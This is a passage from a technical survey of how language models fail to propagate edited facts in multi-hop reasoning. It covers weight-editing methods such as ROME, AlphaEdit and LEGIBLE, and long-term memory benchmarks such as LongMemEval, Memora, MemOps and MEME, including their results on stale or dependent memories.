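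A model may store both facts and still fail if it identifies the bridge entity too late, when the remaining layers no longer hold the second fact. To test this, the researchers took questions where the model had both facts but answered incorrectly, and copied a hidden state from a later layer back into an earlier one, which gave the model another pass through the layers in between. This repaired 32% to 66% of the failures, depending on the model and the token. These figures are upper limits, because a failure counted as repaired if any pair of layers worked. The evidence on timing is mixed, since the bridge entity appeared later in failed cases than in successful ones for four of the six models, but slightly earlier for the other two.

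An edit to a single layer has the same problem. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* uses the example of an edit that moves the Burj Khalifa to Spain. Suppose ROME makes this edit in layer 5. If a question asks where the Burj Khalifa is by name, the right key forms at layer 5 and the model answers "Spain". If it asks for the country of the world's tallest building, the model may not identify the Burj Khalifa until layer 8. By then it has passed the edited layer, and the later layers still hold the original fact.

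By contrast, an edit to the first fact in the chain has to take effect early. If the edit makes the Eiffel Tower the world's tallest building, later layers still need to look up the tower's country, France.

### Repeating the edit in several layers

That January 2026 study tested both cases on GPT-J, using 240 questions in which ROME had edited the first fact and 359 in which it had edited the second. The prompts asked for an immediate answer, without written reasoning. The table's last column comes from a separate test on 100 CounterFact edits and gives the share of similar subjects for which the model still preferred the original answer.

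| Layers edited | Two-hop accuracy, first fact edited | Two-hop accuracy, second fact edited | Average | Similar subjects unaffected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.3% | 3.9% | 16.1% | 76.3% |
| 20 | 3.3% | 10.0% | 6.7% | 65.6% |
| 5, 10, 20 | 27.9% | 12.5% | 20.2% | 50.8% |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17, 20 | 23.3% | 39.8% | 31.6% | 17.0% |

The first two rows fit the hopping-too-late explanation, since early edits work better for the first fact and late edits for the second. But late edits generalize poorly to new wording. When ROME edited the first fact at layer 5, accuracy on a reworded direct question was 92.5%, compared with 31.7% at layer 20. This is probably because the key for a subject depends more on the wording in later layers. The cosine similarity between the keys from the original and reworded prompts, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, fell from about 0.80 at layer 5 to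 0.50 at layer 25.

The third failure is overfitting, where the model repeats the edited fact instead of reasoning from it. For example, after an edit that makes the Eiffel Tower the tallest building, the model answers "Eiffel Tower" when asked which country the tallest building is in. To measure this, the researchers removed that intermediate answer from the model's options and checked whether the correct answer then came first. Among the questions the model got right after the removal, the intermediate answer had outranked the correct one in 29.8% of cases when layer 5 was edited, compared with 3.2% in the unedited model.

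The proposed remedy, Redundant Editing, writes the same fact into as many as six layers, so that a copy is more likely to be available when the model uses it. Editing six layers produced the 15.5-point gain mentioned earlier. All of the gain came from edits to the second fact, while accuracy for the first fact fell slightly. Overfitting rose to 55.8%, the fluency score fell by more than half, and the model no longer gave its original answers for most of the similar subjects.

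That damage makes the gain hard to interpret. When the edit concerns the second fact, the correct answer to the two-hop question is the new object, such as Spain. A model that now outputs "Spain" for many buildings would get some of these questions right without combining the two facts.

### The two-hop curse

Layer order can't be the whole explanation. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) taught models new facts by fine-tuning, which is further training on example texts and can change the weights in every layer. The facts were about fictional people. For example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. All four models, including GPT-4o, learned the individual facts and could usually combine them if they wrote out the steps. When they had to name the birthplace of Russ's spouse immediately, they did no better than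 chance. An early version of the paper called this the two-hop curse.

If layer order were the only obstacle, about half of the pairs should have ended up in the right order by chance. The researchers also forced the order in Llama 3 8B by training the first facts into layers 0 to 12 and the second facts into layers 12 to 24, but accuracy did not improve.

Models could, however, combine new facts that appeared in the same training document or together in the prompt, which fits the strong results for in-context editing on RippleEdits. They also had some success when only the first fact was new. After learning facts such as a fictional person's favorite programming language, Llama 3 8B correctly answered about 20% of questions that referred to the language or other real entity only through the person, compared with about 65% when the questions named it. Many real updates are of this kind, since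 people who move usually go to a city the model already knows about.

Balesni and colleagues suspect a mismatch between outputs and inputs. Learning that Russ's spouse is Hay trains the model to produce "Hay" as an answer, but the second lookup needs a representation of Hay that works as an input. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found a related mismatch in a small eight-layer model trained from scratch on made-up facts. The model could answer new two-hop questions if the second fact had already served as a second hop in other training questions. If it had seen that fact only on its own, it failed however long they trained it.

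One explanation is that, for a single fact, the lower layers already find the answer and the upper layers only convert it into output, so the upper layers never learn to look that fact up. Sharing weights between the lower and upper halves and running the model twice largely removed the problem, because the second pass could use what the lower layers had learned.

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, November 2026) applied this idea to knowledge editing. It separates two kinds of question that MQuAKE's multi-hop score combines. When the edited fact is the last in the chain, the answer is the new object itself, and plain fine-tuning gets 81% to 89% of these questions right. When the edited fact comes earlier, the model must use the new object to find another fact, and accuracy drops to about 30%. For example, a model that has learned that a woman is now a citizen of Japan may, when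 asked for her country's head of state, name that of her old country or just answer "Japan". In Shi's main test set, 241 of 300 questions were of the easier kind, so the overall score largely hid the failure.

Shi compared the model's hidden state after a phrase like "the country she is a citizen of" with the original model's hidden state after the word "Japan" in a neutral sentence. Fine-tuning had not brought the two closer. When Shi replaced the first state with the second and changed nothing else, accuracy on Qwen2.5 7B rose to about 54%, up from 21% to 28% depending on the editing method. So the model could often do the second lookup, but the edit had not given it the right input.

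Shi's method, LEGIBLE, adds a term to the training objective that corrects this:

L_read = ‖h_t(d(s)) − e_t(o)‖² / ‖e_t(o)‖²

Here d(s) is a description such as "the country of citizenship of s", and h_t is the edited model's hidden state at layer t after processing that description. The target e_t(o) is the original model's hidden state after processing the new object o. A second term keeps the same relation unchanged for a few other subjects. The table shows accuracy on questions where the edited fact is the bridge.

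| Model | Original facts, before editing | After fine-tuning | After LEGIBLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 54% | 30% | 71% |
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 30% | 62% |
| Qwen3 8B | 52% | 30% | 63% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 61% | 38% | 78% |

After LEGIBLE, the models combined edited facts more reliably than they had combined their original ones. The scoring was lenient, because an answer counted as correct if it contained the right name for either of two wordings of the question. When a stricter rule rejected answers that also named the bridge or the old answer, LEGIBLE's score on Qwen2.5 7B fell to 50%, still above the 35% for the original facts. LEGIBLE still had side effects on that model, where about a third of previously correct answers about other subjects of the same relation were wrong after the edit.

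Shi also tested AlphaEdit, a newer method in the same family as ROME. It scored 46% to 53% when the edited fact came first in the chain, but only 2% to 12% when the question didn't name the subject of the edited fact. This gap is expected from a method that ties its edit to a key formed from the subject's name.

### Which other facts change with an edit?

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, looked for a way to predict which facts an edit will affect. For a question q with answer a, the gradient ∇θ P(a|q) lists how the probability of the answer would respond to a small change in each of the model's weights θ. Their measure, GradSim, is the cosine similarity between the gradients of two facts x and y:

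GradSim(x, y) = cos(∇θ P(a_x|q_x), ∇θ P(a_y|q_y))

The intuition comes from calculus. A small change Δθ in the weights changes the probability of y's answer by roughly ∇θ P(a_y|q_y) · Δθ. If Δθ follows the gradient of x, the effect on y is large only when the two gradients point in similar directions. The argument is only approximate for ROME, which doesn't follow the gradient in this way.

The researchers tested ROME and MEMIT on GPT-2 XL and LLaMA 2 7B, using RippleEdits. The correlation between GradSim and how well an edit carried over to its consequences was as high as 0.85. The results formed two clusters, which the researchers attribute to successful and failed edits, so part of the correlation may reflect whether the edit worked. They found no significant correlation for facts that should have stayed the same.

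A high GradSim suggests that an edit will affect another statement, whether or not it should. After an edit made Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, the models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The statement and its negation had very similar gradients. The models could also answer "Syria" when asked what language DiCaprio speaks, and the gradient for that answer was closer to the edited fact's than the gradient for "Arabic" was. In Baichuan, a Chinese and English model, gradient similarity between the two languages was near zero, and edits made in one language rarely worked in the other. Qin and colleagues note that they have shown only a correlation, and they don't offer a way to improve propagation.

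### Does written reasoning help?

Writing out the steps avoids the problem of layer order. Once the model has written "Burj Khalifa", it processes the name from the first layer, as if the user had typed it. That probably explains why the models in the two-hop experiments did much better with written reasoning. But a weight edit can damage a model's ability to write its reasoning, and the reasoning can lead the model to reject the edit.

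In *CRANE*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found both problems in models that answer questions about images. One of these models, Vision-R1, writes its reasoning between special markers before it answers. Teacher forcing, a common way to score edits, supplies the expected answer token by token and checks whether the model would have predicted each one. The model writes no reasoning during this test, and by this measure nearly all of the edits worked.

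The researchers compared the teacher-forcing score with Grounded Success, which requires both a correct answer and reasoning that relies on the edited fact. A language model acting as judge read the whole chain of reasoning. On Vision-R1, Grounded Success was between 5.5 and 99 percentage points lower than the teacher-forcing score, depending on the editing method and on whether the image contradicted the edit.

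After fine-tuning, Vision-R1 never put its reasoning inside the markers that the correct format requires. The same happened with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only small added matrices. With these two methods, between 18% and 28% of outputs were repetitive or garbled. LoRA still reached 73.4% Grounded Success on images that did not contradict the edit, so the judge apparently accepted reasoning outside the markers. Another method, GRACE, intercepts questions that match a stored edit. On Qwen2.5-VL, it succeeded on 91.2% of the original questions but only 0.2% of reworded ones.

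When the edit was in the prompt, Vision-R1's reasoning often contradicted it. In one example, the edit identified an image of the central library of the National Autonomous University of Mexico as Brasenose College, Oxford, but the model recognized the library and rejected the edit. Its Grounded Success was 57.2% when the image was compatible with the edit and 10.8% when it was not. LLaVA-1.5, which doesn't write out its reasoning, scored 99.7% and 92.3%. Whether rejecting the edit counts as a failure depends on the edit's purpose, since a model that relies on the image instead of a false caption identifies the building correctly.

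CRANE, the researchers' own system, retrieves edits from a store and uses a model trained to follow them even when an image contradicts them. On multi-hop questions with such images, it used the edited entity in its reasoning 96.9% of the time but gave the correct final answer only 40.8% of the time. A test that checked only whether the edited entity appeared in the reasoning would have missed most of those errors.

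### How deeply does a model believe an implanted fact?

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) introduced a broader test of whether a model treats an implanted fact like something it learned in its original training. The experiments used 24 false facts, ranging from plausible ones (the golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022) to absurd ones (gravity follows an inverse cube law), and most were run on Llama 3.3 70B. They compared three ways to implant a fact: a prompt written to be as convincing as possible, AlphaEdit, and synthetic document finetuning, which trains the model on 40,000 generated articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat the fact as true.

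They measured three properties:

- **Generality** is whether the model uses the fact in related tasks. For the false fact that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, they asked for smart-oven code, safety procedures for a commercial bakery, and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget.
- **Robustness** is whether the belief survives scrutiny. They told the model that it had been trained on something false, asked it to find errors in a text that assumed the fact, and had another model argue against the fact for four turns.
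- **Internal representation** is whether the model's hidden states for the implanted fact resemble those for true statements. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell true statements from false ones, and then applied it to the implanted fact. A stricter version trained the probe specifically to find implanted falsehoods.

| Method | Generality | Robustness | Internal representation |
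|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing prompt | Passes for most facts | Fails | Passes the ordinary probe, fails the stricter one |
| AlphaEdit | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Synthetic documents | Passes for most facts | Passes, except for some absurd facts | Passes the ordinary probe for most facts, and the stricter one only for the most plausible |

A model could pass one test and fail another on the same fact. After training on documents about inverse cube gravity, the model used the false law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. In tests of Qwen3 32B on six of the facts, reasoning for up to 1,200 tokens did not consistently weaken the implanted belief, even with instructions to look for contradictions.

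When Slocum and colleagues trained the model on paraphrases of a single description instead of varied synthetic documents, it did about as well on direct questions but much worse on the tests of generality. The researchers had generated the varied documents from a detailed description of a world in which the fact was true, including some of its implications, so the training may have directly taught some of the consequences they later tested. This makes the success of synthetic documents weaker evidence of propagation.

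The comparison also put AlphaEdit at a disadvantage, because it is designed for short factual statements and the researchers had to break each description into many separate edits. Still, generating more rewordings of those edits did not consistently help. Synthetic documents worked better, but each fact took about 20 million tokens of text, which cost roughly $80 to generate. That may be reasonable for a safety experiment, but it would be expensive for routine memory updates, such as recording a user's move to Portland.

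## Can standard long-term memory benchmarks detect a failed update?

Developers of assistants mostly avoid the drawbacks of weight editing by keeping facts about the user in a memory store. They compare memory systems on a small set of public benchmarks, nearly all of which consist of a long history of conversations followed by questions about it. A system can answer many of these questions just by finding the right passage, so a high score may be weak evidence that it handles changed facts correctly. The strength of that evidence depends on how many changes the history contains and what the questions test about them.

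### Three benchmarks of long conversations

LoCoMo, from *Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (Maharana, Lee and colleagues, 2024), is one of the most widely used long-term memory benchmarks. Researchers usually run ten of its conversations, each about 16,000 tokens long, in which two simulated people chat about their lives over as many as 32 sessions. Of the 1,986 questions, most researchers drop those with a false premise and score the other 1,540. According to *AMA* (2026), 841 of these are single-hop, meaning that one fact from one session is enough to answer them. Such a question might be what pet one of the speakers adopted.

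In *From Recall to Forgetting*, Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026) counted the updates and deletions that a system must take into account to answer each benchmark's questions. For LoCoMo, the count was zero, so a system that never revised a record could get full marks, leaving aside the errors in the answer key that *We audited LoCoMo* (penfieldlabs, 2026) describes. Uddin, Shubham and colleagues also found that 94% of LoCoMo's questions need evidence from at most two earlier sessions.

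*LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tests updates in 78 of its 500 questions about conversations between a user and an assistant. For each of these knowledge-update questions, the user mentions a fact in one session and a changed version of it in a later one, and the system has to give the current value. For example, the correct answer to "Where did Rachel move to?" is the suburbs. The standard history is about 115,000 tokens per question, and a longer version has 500 sessions and about 1.5 million tokens.

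The researchers made the facts hard to notice. For example, the simulated user mentions a new car in passing while asking for help with car insurance. Real users often reveal changes this way, as with the utilities in Portland. But the researchers chose the surrounding sessions so that nothing in them would conflict with the answer. That keeps the answer key reliable, but it means nobody deliberately put a commute or a gym in the history for the move to affect. The scoring is also lenient, because the LLM judge is told to accept an answer that gives the old value along with the new one.

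In a small pilot study in August 2024, human testers typed short versions of LongMemEval's chat histories into ChatGPT and then asked 97 questions. With GPT-4o, ChatGPT answered 57.7% correctly, compared with 91.8% when the same model read the conversations directly. ChatGPT usually recorded the relevant fact at once, but it often altered the record later while compressing its memories. A tester who finds a wrong value after an update therefore can't assume that the update caused it.

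*Beyond a Million Tokens* (Tavakoli, Salemi and colleagues, 2025) introduces BEAM, a larger benchmark of 100 generated conversations, each with a continuous storyline and between 100,000 and 10 million tokens long. For each conversation, the researchers chose two questions on each of ten abilities, 2,000 in total. One ability is information update. If the user plans a wedding for June and later postpones it to September, a question might ask for the date. Another is contradiction resolution, which requires the system to notice that two distant statements are inconsistent. The first drafts of the storylines were likely to contain too few changes to test these abilities, so the researchers had GPT-4.1 add some.

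BEAM has only two update questions per conversation. *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (2026) uses only the 20 shortest conversations, which gives it 40 update questions, so each answer moves the score by up to 2.5 points. BEAM also has multi-hop questions, but they form a separate category and don't have to involve a fact that changed.

### FactConsolidation: MQuAKE's edits as memories

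FactConsolidation, a task in MemoryAgentBench, centers on questions that combine the two. In *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions*, Hu, Wang and McAuley (2026) built it from MQuAKE's counterfactual edit pairs and reused MQuAKE's questions. The MQuAKE team changed a model's weights, whereas Hu and colleagues give the system a text that states the true fact and later its false replacement. They join many such pairs into texts of 6,000 to 262,000 tokens and feed them to the system in chunks, telling it to memorize each chunk.

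A single-hop question asks for a changed fact directly, such as which country a tool comes from. A multi-hop question might ask where a person's spouse died. The facts carry serial numbers, and the prompt tells the system that a larger number means a newer fact and that it should use the newest one. This makes the task much easier than a real update in one respect, because the system never has to work out that something has changed or which value is current.

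Scores on multi-hop questions are still very low. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in the main experiment, which used the longest texts. The last five systems all used GPT-4o-mini to write their answers.

| System | How it remembers | Single-hop | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | Text in the context window | 78 | 28 |
| GPT-4o | Text in the context window | 60 | 5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Text in the context window | 36 | 5 |
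| HippoRAG-v2 | Search over a graph of facts | 54 | 5 |
| BM25 | Keyword search | 48 | 3 |
| MemGPT | Memory that the model manages | 28 | 3 |
| Mem0 | Extracted facts | 18 | 2 |
| Zep | Graph with dates | 7 | 3 |

GPT-5-mini had the best multi-hop score of the systems Hu and colleagues tested. The tested models are now well behind the strongest ones, so current systems would probably do better. The low scores also don't all come from confusing old facts with new ones. GPT-4o's context window holds less than half of the longest text, so the test program discarded the oldest chunks.

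Hu and colleagues ran a smaller check with shorter texts, which both models could read in full:

| Model | Single-hop, 6K tokens | Single-hop, 32K tokens | Multi-hop, 6K tokens | Multi-hop, 32K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92% | 88% | 28% | 10% |
| o4-mini | 100% | 61% | 80% | 14% |

A rough calculation suggests that the two models failed for different reasons. If GPT-4o found each of the two to four links in a chain 88% of the time and its errors were independent, it would answer 60% to 77% of the multi-hop questions correctly at 32,000 tokens. It answered 10% correctly, so its main difficulty was probably combining the facts. For o4-mini, the same calculation gives 14% to 37%, and it scored 14%. Much of its difficulty may have been finding the current facts among so many others. Its large lead on the short texts probably comes from reasoning in writing before it answers, as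 in the two-hop experiments.

FactConsolidation may also inherit MQuAKE's conflicts between edits, especially in the long texts, which contain a great many edits. o4-mini's score of 80% shows that most of the expected answers are right for the shortest text, but it doesn't show this for the longest. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026) reports that 4 of the 100 multi-hop questions for the shortest text have no complete path through the supplied facts.

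The task is limited as a test of propagation because the system receives all the facts, including the corrections, before anyone asks a question. Nothing prompts the system to draw a conclusion from the old facts and store it, so it has no stored conclusion that could go out of date. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* adds this step by asking a question as soon as the facts on the old path have arrived, storing the intermediate answer in memory, and asking the final question after all the corrections. Only 67 of the 100 questions could be adapted this way. In 29 of the others, the old path was never complete before its correction arrived.

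### Supersede: replacing the full history with notes

*Supersede* (Patel, 2026) used LongMemEval's 78 update questions to measure how much accuracy an assistant loses when it has to maintain its own memory. In one condition, the model read all the relevant sessions, usually about two, and then answered. In the other, it saw one session at a time and kept notes of at most 300 characters, which it rewrote after each session. It could not reread any session and answered from the notes alone.

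| Model | Full context | 300 characters of notes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82% | 63% |
| GPT-4.1 | 91% | 64% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 77% |

GPT-5.4 answered 13 questions correctly only when given the full context and one only when given the notes, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The facts were also hard to find in ordinary conversation. Patel generated artificial histories that stated changes plainly. In one, a user in Chicago later writes, "I moved again; I'm in Atlanta now". The strongest models answered every question about these histories correctly when given the full history. A benchmark made only of such announcements would miss this problem.

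A limit of 300 characters, or about 50 words, may be too short, so Patel tested a higher limit with GPT-4.1 mini on 25 of the questions, using histories of about 48 sessions. With 300 characters of notes, accuracy was 28%, down from 68% for the short histories. Raising the limit to about 7,150 characters changed every answer, but accuracy stayed at 28%. With so few questions, the test could have missed a moderate improvement.

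Patel calls the loss a "supersession gap", but the experiment doesn't show that it is specific to updates, because Patel tested only update questions. When GPT-5.4 was asked where Rachel had moved, it answered from its notes that it had no information about Rachel. It had lost the fact altogether, which could just as easily happen to a fact that never changed. Testing the same notes with questions about unchanged facts would show whether updates are harder to retain. If accuracy on those questions fell just as far, the loss would come from short notes dropping information in general, not from a special difficulty in replacing a value.

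Patel also trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B, on artificial histories, rewarding it for giving the current value. Its score on the real questions rose from 7 to 13 out of 78, based on a single training run.

The opposite problem arises when a store keeps both values. *StaleBench* (2026) tests retrieval with real facts that changed over time. In a controlled comparison, two systems matched on every query in whether the current value came first in the search results, yet their final answers differed by 29.5 points in one case and 65.6 in another when the model could not see the dates. A test that checked only the first result would miss this failure, because if outdated records remain further down the list, the model reads contradictory statements and its answer can depend on details such as their order.

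### Memora: a penalty for outdated information

Uddin and colleagues built Memora, a benchmark that penalizes answers that rely on obsolete information, even if they also include the right information. They simulated ten users over a week, a month and a quarter, and recorded what the assistant should remember after every session. The quarterly histories average 1,991 sessions and about 1,171 changes to memory, of which 18% are updates and 19% deletions.

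The 600 questions cover three tasks: remembering, reasoning and recommending. Remembering might mean writing a project summary with everything the user has mentioned so far. Reasoning might mean working out what remains of a monthly budget after a series of expenses. Recommending requires a suggestion that fits the user's current preferences. For a user who used to love Christopher Nolan's films but has grown bored of them, *The Grand Budapest Hotel* may be a good suggestion, but another Nolan film is not.

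Each question comes with a list of criteria. Presence criteria name valid information that the answer should include, and forgetting criteria name obsolete information that it should leave out. Three language models judge each criterion and the majority decides, which agreed with human annotators 88.3% of the time. The score, Forgetting-Aware Memory Accuracy or FAMA, is:

FAMA = max(0, MPA − λ(1 − FAA)), where λ = N_forget / (N_presence + N_forget)

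MPA is the share of presence criteria that the answer meets, and FAA is the share of forgetting criteria it meets. N_presence and N_forget are the numbers of each. For example, if a user who has moved to Portland asks for restaurants near home, there might be three presence criteria (Portland, the peanut allergy and a taste for Thai food) and one forgetting criterion (nothing based on the Seattle address). An answer that meets the first three but also suggests a place in Seattle has an MPA of 1 and an FAA of 0. With λ = 1/4, it scores 0.75. With one presence criterion and three forgetting criteria, an answer that met the presence criterion but failed all three forgetting criteria would score 0.25. A system that wiped its memory would avoid every penalty, but it would score close to zero because it would meet few presence criteria.

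The penalty changes some rankings. On the monthly histories, the memory system MemoryOS scored higher than Nemori for presence alone, 112.8 to 105.4 out of a possible 300 across the three tasks, but Nemori was ahead after penalties of 28.4 and 15.4 respectively. The average penalty for the six memory systems in the study grew from 18.2 points on the weekly histories to 29.5 on the quarterly ones. For language models that read the history directly, without extra reasoning, it fell from 32.6 to 17.8. Uddin and colleagues attribute this fall to the limited context window, which could not hold the longer histories, so the models lost the outdated facts along with the current ones.

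A low penalty can therefore mean that a system remembers very little, and a low FAMA score doesn't necessarily mean that it used stale memories. The researchers examined 75 errors by hand, 25 for each task. Outdated information caused 16 of the recommending errors, but incomplete retrieval caused 18 of the remembering errors and all 25 of the reasoning errors.

*When Memory Spans Months*, a post by Genies, the company that developed Memora with university researchers, reports a spot check of a newer model on one simulated user. Claude Fable 5 scored between 22 and 25 out of 100 for remembering over three months, about the same as GPT-5.2 had scored in the full study. Genies concludes that stronger models do not solve the problem. But these models had no memory system and so lacked access to most of the history, which means their scores can't establish whether they would have handled the updates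 in it. The best memory system in the original study, A-Mem, scored 40.8 on the same task with the much weaker GPT-4o-mini.

### MemOps: what went wrong?

In *MemOps*, Hao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these kinds of error. Their benchmark has 2,006 questions based on 403 generated conversations. Each conversation comes with a record of the changes the system should have made to its memory: the message that required each change, the fact it concerned, the old and new values, and the user's exact words as evidence. The changes include storing, updating and forgetting a fact, and inferring something from several hints. Some conversations combine several of these.

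The questions test different points at which an update can fail. Some ask which messages called for a change, which reveals whether the system missed a fact. Others ask what a change applied to, which reveals wrong bindings, as when a user corrects a work address and the assistant changes the home address. Others ask for the state after the change. Some questions offer several plausible candidates, including old values, and there are also practical tasks such as filling in a form or calculating a reimbursement. An LLM judge separately records how often answers rely on an outdated value, called the stale value rate.

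Hao and colleagues asked every question twice, once right after the relevant conversation and once with that conversation scattered through about 60,000 tokens of unrelated chat. The table shows some results for the second setting. The two search systems retrieve either whole sessions or single messages and pass them to GPT-4.1 mini.

| System | Update questions | Choosing among candidates | Practical tasks | Stale value rate |
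|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, full history | 82.5% | 96.3% | 81.6% | 2.9% |
| Search by session | 82.1% | 96.0% | 83.9% | 4.2% |
| Search by message | 51.9% | 78.5% | 58.1% | 13.6% |
| MemOS | 80.2% | 93.5% | 77.2% | 5.2% |
| Mem0 | 51.0% | 93.8% | 38.2% | 10.2% |

The results for Mem0 show how much the wording of a question matters. When a question listed the candidates, Mem0 nearly always picked the right one. When it had to use the same kind of information in a practical task, it failed more than half the time. A benchmark with only the first kind of question would have ranked it level with MemOS. Hao and colleagues explain that Mem0 stores short extracted facts, which often lack the order of events and the surrounding details. MemOS keeps longer passages close to the original conversation. (Most of the researchers, including the first author, work at MemTensor, the company behind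 MemOS. Plain search by session did slightly better than MemOS in all four columns, so the comparison isn't simply flattering to their product.)

Mem0 got about half of the update questions wrong, but its stale value rate was only 10%. Although the two figures may not cover exactly the same questions, they suggest that old values account for a minority of its errors, as they did for LLaMA on RippleEdits.

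Systems had the most trouble reconstructing a sequence of changes. When questions asked for the order of earlier and current states, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 86.6% right after the conversation to 39.0% in the long history. An assistant with this weakness might know the user's current address but be unable to list the previous ones in order. Smaller differences are less reliable. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Flash appeared to do slightly better in the long history than right after the conversation, which Hao and colleagues attribute partly to inconsistent judging.

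### Would any of these tests catch the old commute?

Suppose an assistant has stored the user's new address in Portland and their remark about renting ten minutes' walk from the office, but still has the 35-minute commute in memory. The table shows how it would do on the closest question each benchmark design allows.

| Test | Closest question | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | A fact that never changed | Passes |
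| LongMemEval, BEAM, Supersede | Where does the user live now? | Passes |
| FactConsolidation | Which state does the user live in? | Passes if it can combine two facts |
| Memora | Can you suggest a gym near home? | Fails if it suggests one in Seattle |
| MemOps | When should the user leave for work? | Fails if the testers include this question |

Memora could catch the outdated gym recommendation, because Seattle would be on the list of things to leave out. It would catch the outdated commute time only if the simulation had also marked the 35 minutes as obsolete. Its forgetting criteria come from the changes the simulator made, and a separate check rejects any conversation that introduces information beyond the planned change.

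MemOps comes closest to detecting a failed update. About a fifth of its questions require several steps, and the expected answers to those questions spell out the reasoning. A practical task could therefore require the assistant to combine the new address with the remark about the office. But the stale value rate covers only values that the user has replaced, so it would not cover the 35 minutes, which this user never replaced.

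The answers to FactConsolidation's multi-hop questions change when an earlier fact does, but the system works them out for the first time after the change. The commute is harder because the store already contains an old answer. To catch the error reliably, a tester has to put the dependent fact in the history, change the fact it rests on, and then ask about the dependent one. The benchmark in *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) includes cases like this, where the dependency is stated, and classifies repeating the old result as a "stale derivation".

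## Do assistants revise memories that depend on a changed fact?

Two benchmarks from May 2026 test this directly. In *MEME*, the user tells the assistant in advance what depends on what, for example that they will take the subway to work if they ever move. In *STALE*, by Chao and colleagues, the assistant has to infer the connection. Existing memory systems failed nearly all of MEME's questions about dependent facts, and none scored more than 18% on STALE. The best model that read STALE's full conversations scored 55.2%. Some of STALE's expected answers are debatable, but this affects its highest scores more than its lowest.

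### MEME: the user states the rule

*MEME* builds its conversations from two hand-made graphs of facts. One describes a person's life, with 39 items such as home, employer, medication and commute, and 34 dependencies between them. The other describes a software project, with 51 items and 27 dependencies. The dependencies never form a loop, so a program can work out the consequences of a change one step at a time.

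Suppose that v is a dependent fact, vᵢ is the fact it rests on, and vᵢ\* is the new value of vᵢ. The value of v after the change is then:

v\* = φᵥ(vᵢ\*) if the user has given a replacement rule φᵥ (Cascade)

v\* = ⊥ if the user has given no such rule (Absence)

In one conversation, the user bikes to work because they live in the Zaravel Heights district, and says they will switch to the subway if they move. They then move, so the correct answer to "How do I get to work?" is the subway. If they had said only that their commute depended on where they lived, the correct answer would be "uncertain", written ⊥.

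Some chains have two steps. One user says that if their health changes, they will do yoga twice a week, and that if their exercise routine changes, they will work out at Crysthene Pool. When their tendinitis clears up, the assistant has to apply both rules to say where they exercise.

MEME is easier than real life in one respect. Even in the Absence task, the user tells the assistant outright that a fact depends on where they live and would change if they moved, so the assistant only has to remember this and notice the move. The names are invented, so a model can't answer from general knowledge.

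There are 100 test conversations, or episodes, each about 35,000 tokens long. In each episode, five sessions contain the relevant facts, and the change comes in the fifth. The other sessions are unrelated chat. Of the 684 questions, 164 test Cascade and 120 test Absence. The others test simpler skills, including Exact Recall (repeating a fact word for word), Aggregation (combining facts from separate sessions) and Tracking (listing every past value of a fact in order).

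The researchers tested six memory systems, all with GPT-4.1 mini managing the memory and answering the questions. For Cascade and Absence, a system got credit only if it had also answered correctly before the change.

| System | What it stores | Exact Recall | Aggregation | Tracking | Cascade | Absence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | Original text, with keyword search | 100% | 5% | 16% | 2% | 0% |
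| text-embedding-3-small | Original text, with search by meaning | 96% | 33% | 46% | 4% | 0% |
| Mem0 | Extracted facts | 67% | 35% | 43% | 3% | 0% |
| Graphiti | A graph of dated facts | 3% | 1% | 4% | 2% | 1% |
| MD-flat | One text file that the model edits | 94% | 45% | 77% | 5% | 6% |
| Karpathy Wiki | Daily logs and articles made from them | 11% | 18% | 27% | 1% | 3% |
| Average | | 62% | 23% | 35% | 3% | 2% |

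On average, a system got about five Cascade questions and two Absence questions right. The low scores of Graphiti and Karpathy Wiki are weak evidence about how they handle dependencies, because both also did badly on ordinary facts. Graphiti instructs its model to paraphrase, which explains its score for word-for-word recall. MD-flat, a simple baseline that the researchers wrote, is more informative because it recalled 94% of the exact facts and 77% of the histories. But when the user from Zaravel Heights asked how they get to work after the move, it answered, "You bike to work."

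Systems averaged 3% on Cascade whether the dependent fact was one step from the change or two, so long chains don't explain the low scores. But with scores this close to zero, MEME could hardly have detected an effect of distance. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (November 2026) did find one. It tests which dependent memories a system withdraws, rather than how it answers questions. Its F1 score is high only if the system withdraws most of the right memories and few of the wrong ones. Mem0 scored 65 out of 100 for memories one step from the change, 47 at two steps, and 31 at three or more, but these figures come from only 40 cases.

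### Could the model have worked out the answers?

To check that the questions were answerable, MEME gave four models only the relevant facts, with no memory system and no unrelated chat.

| Model | Cascade | Absence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 93% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60% | 80% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 74% | 37% |

GPT-4.1 mini could therefore apply a stated rule about three quarters of the time when given little else. It was much worse at recognizing that a fact had become uncertain, and even Opus 4.7 missed about a quarter of the questions that tested this.

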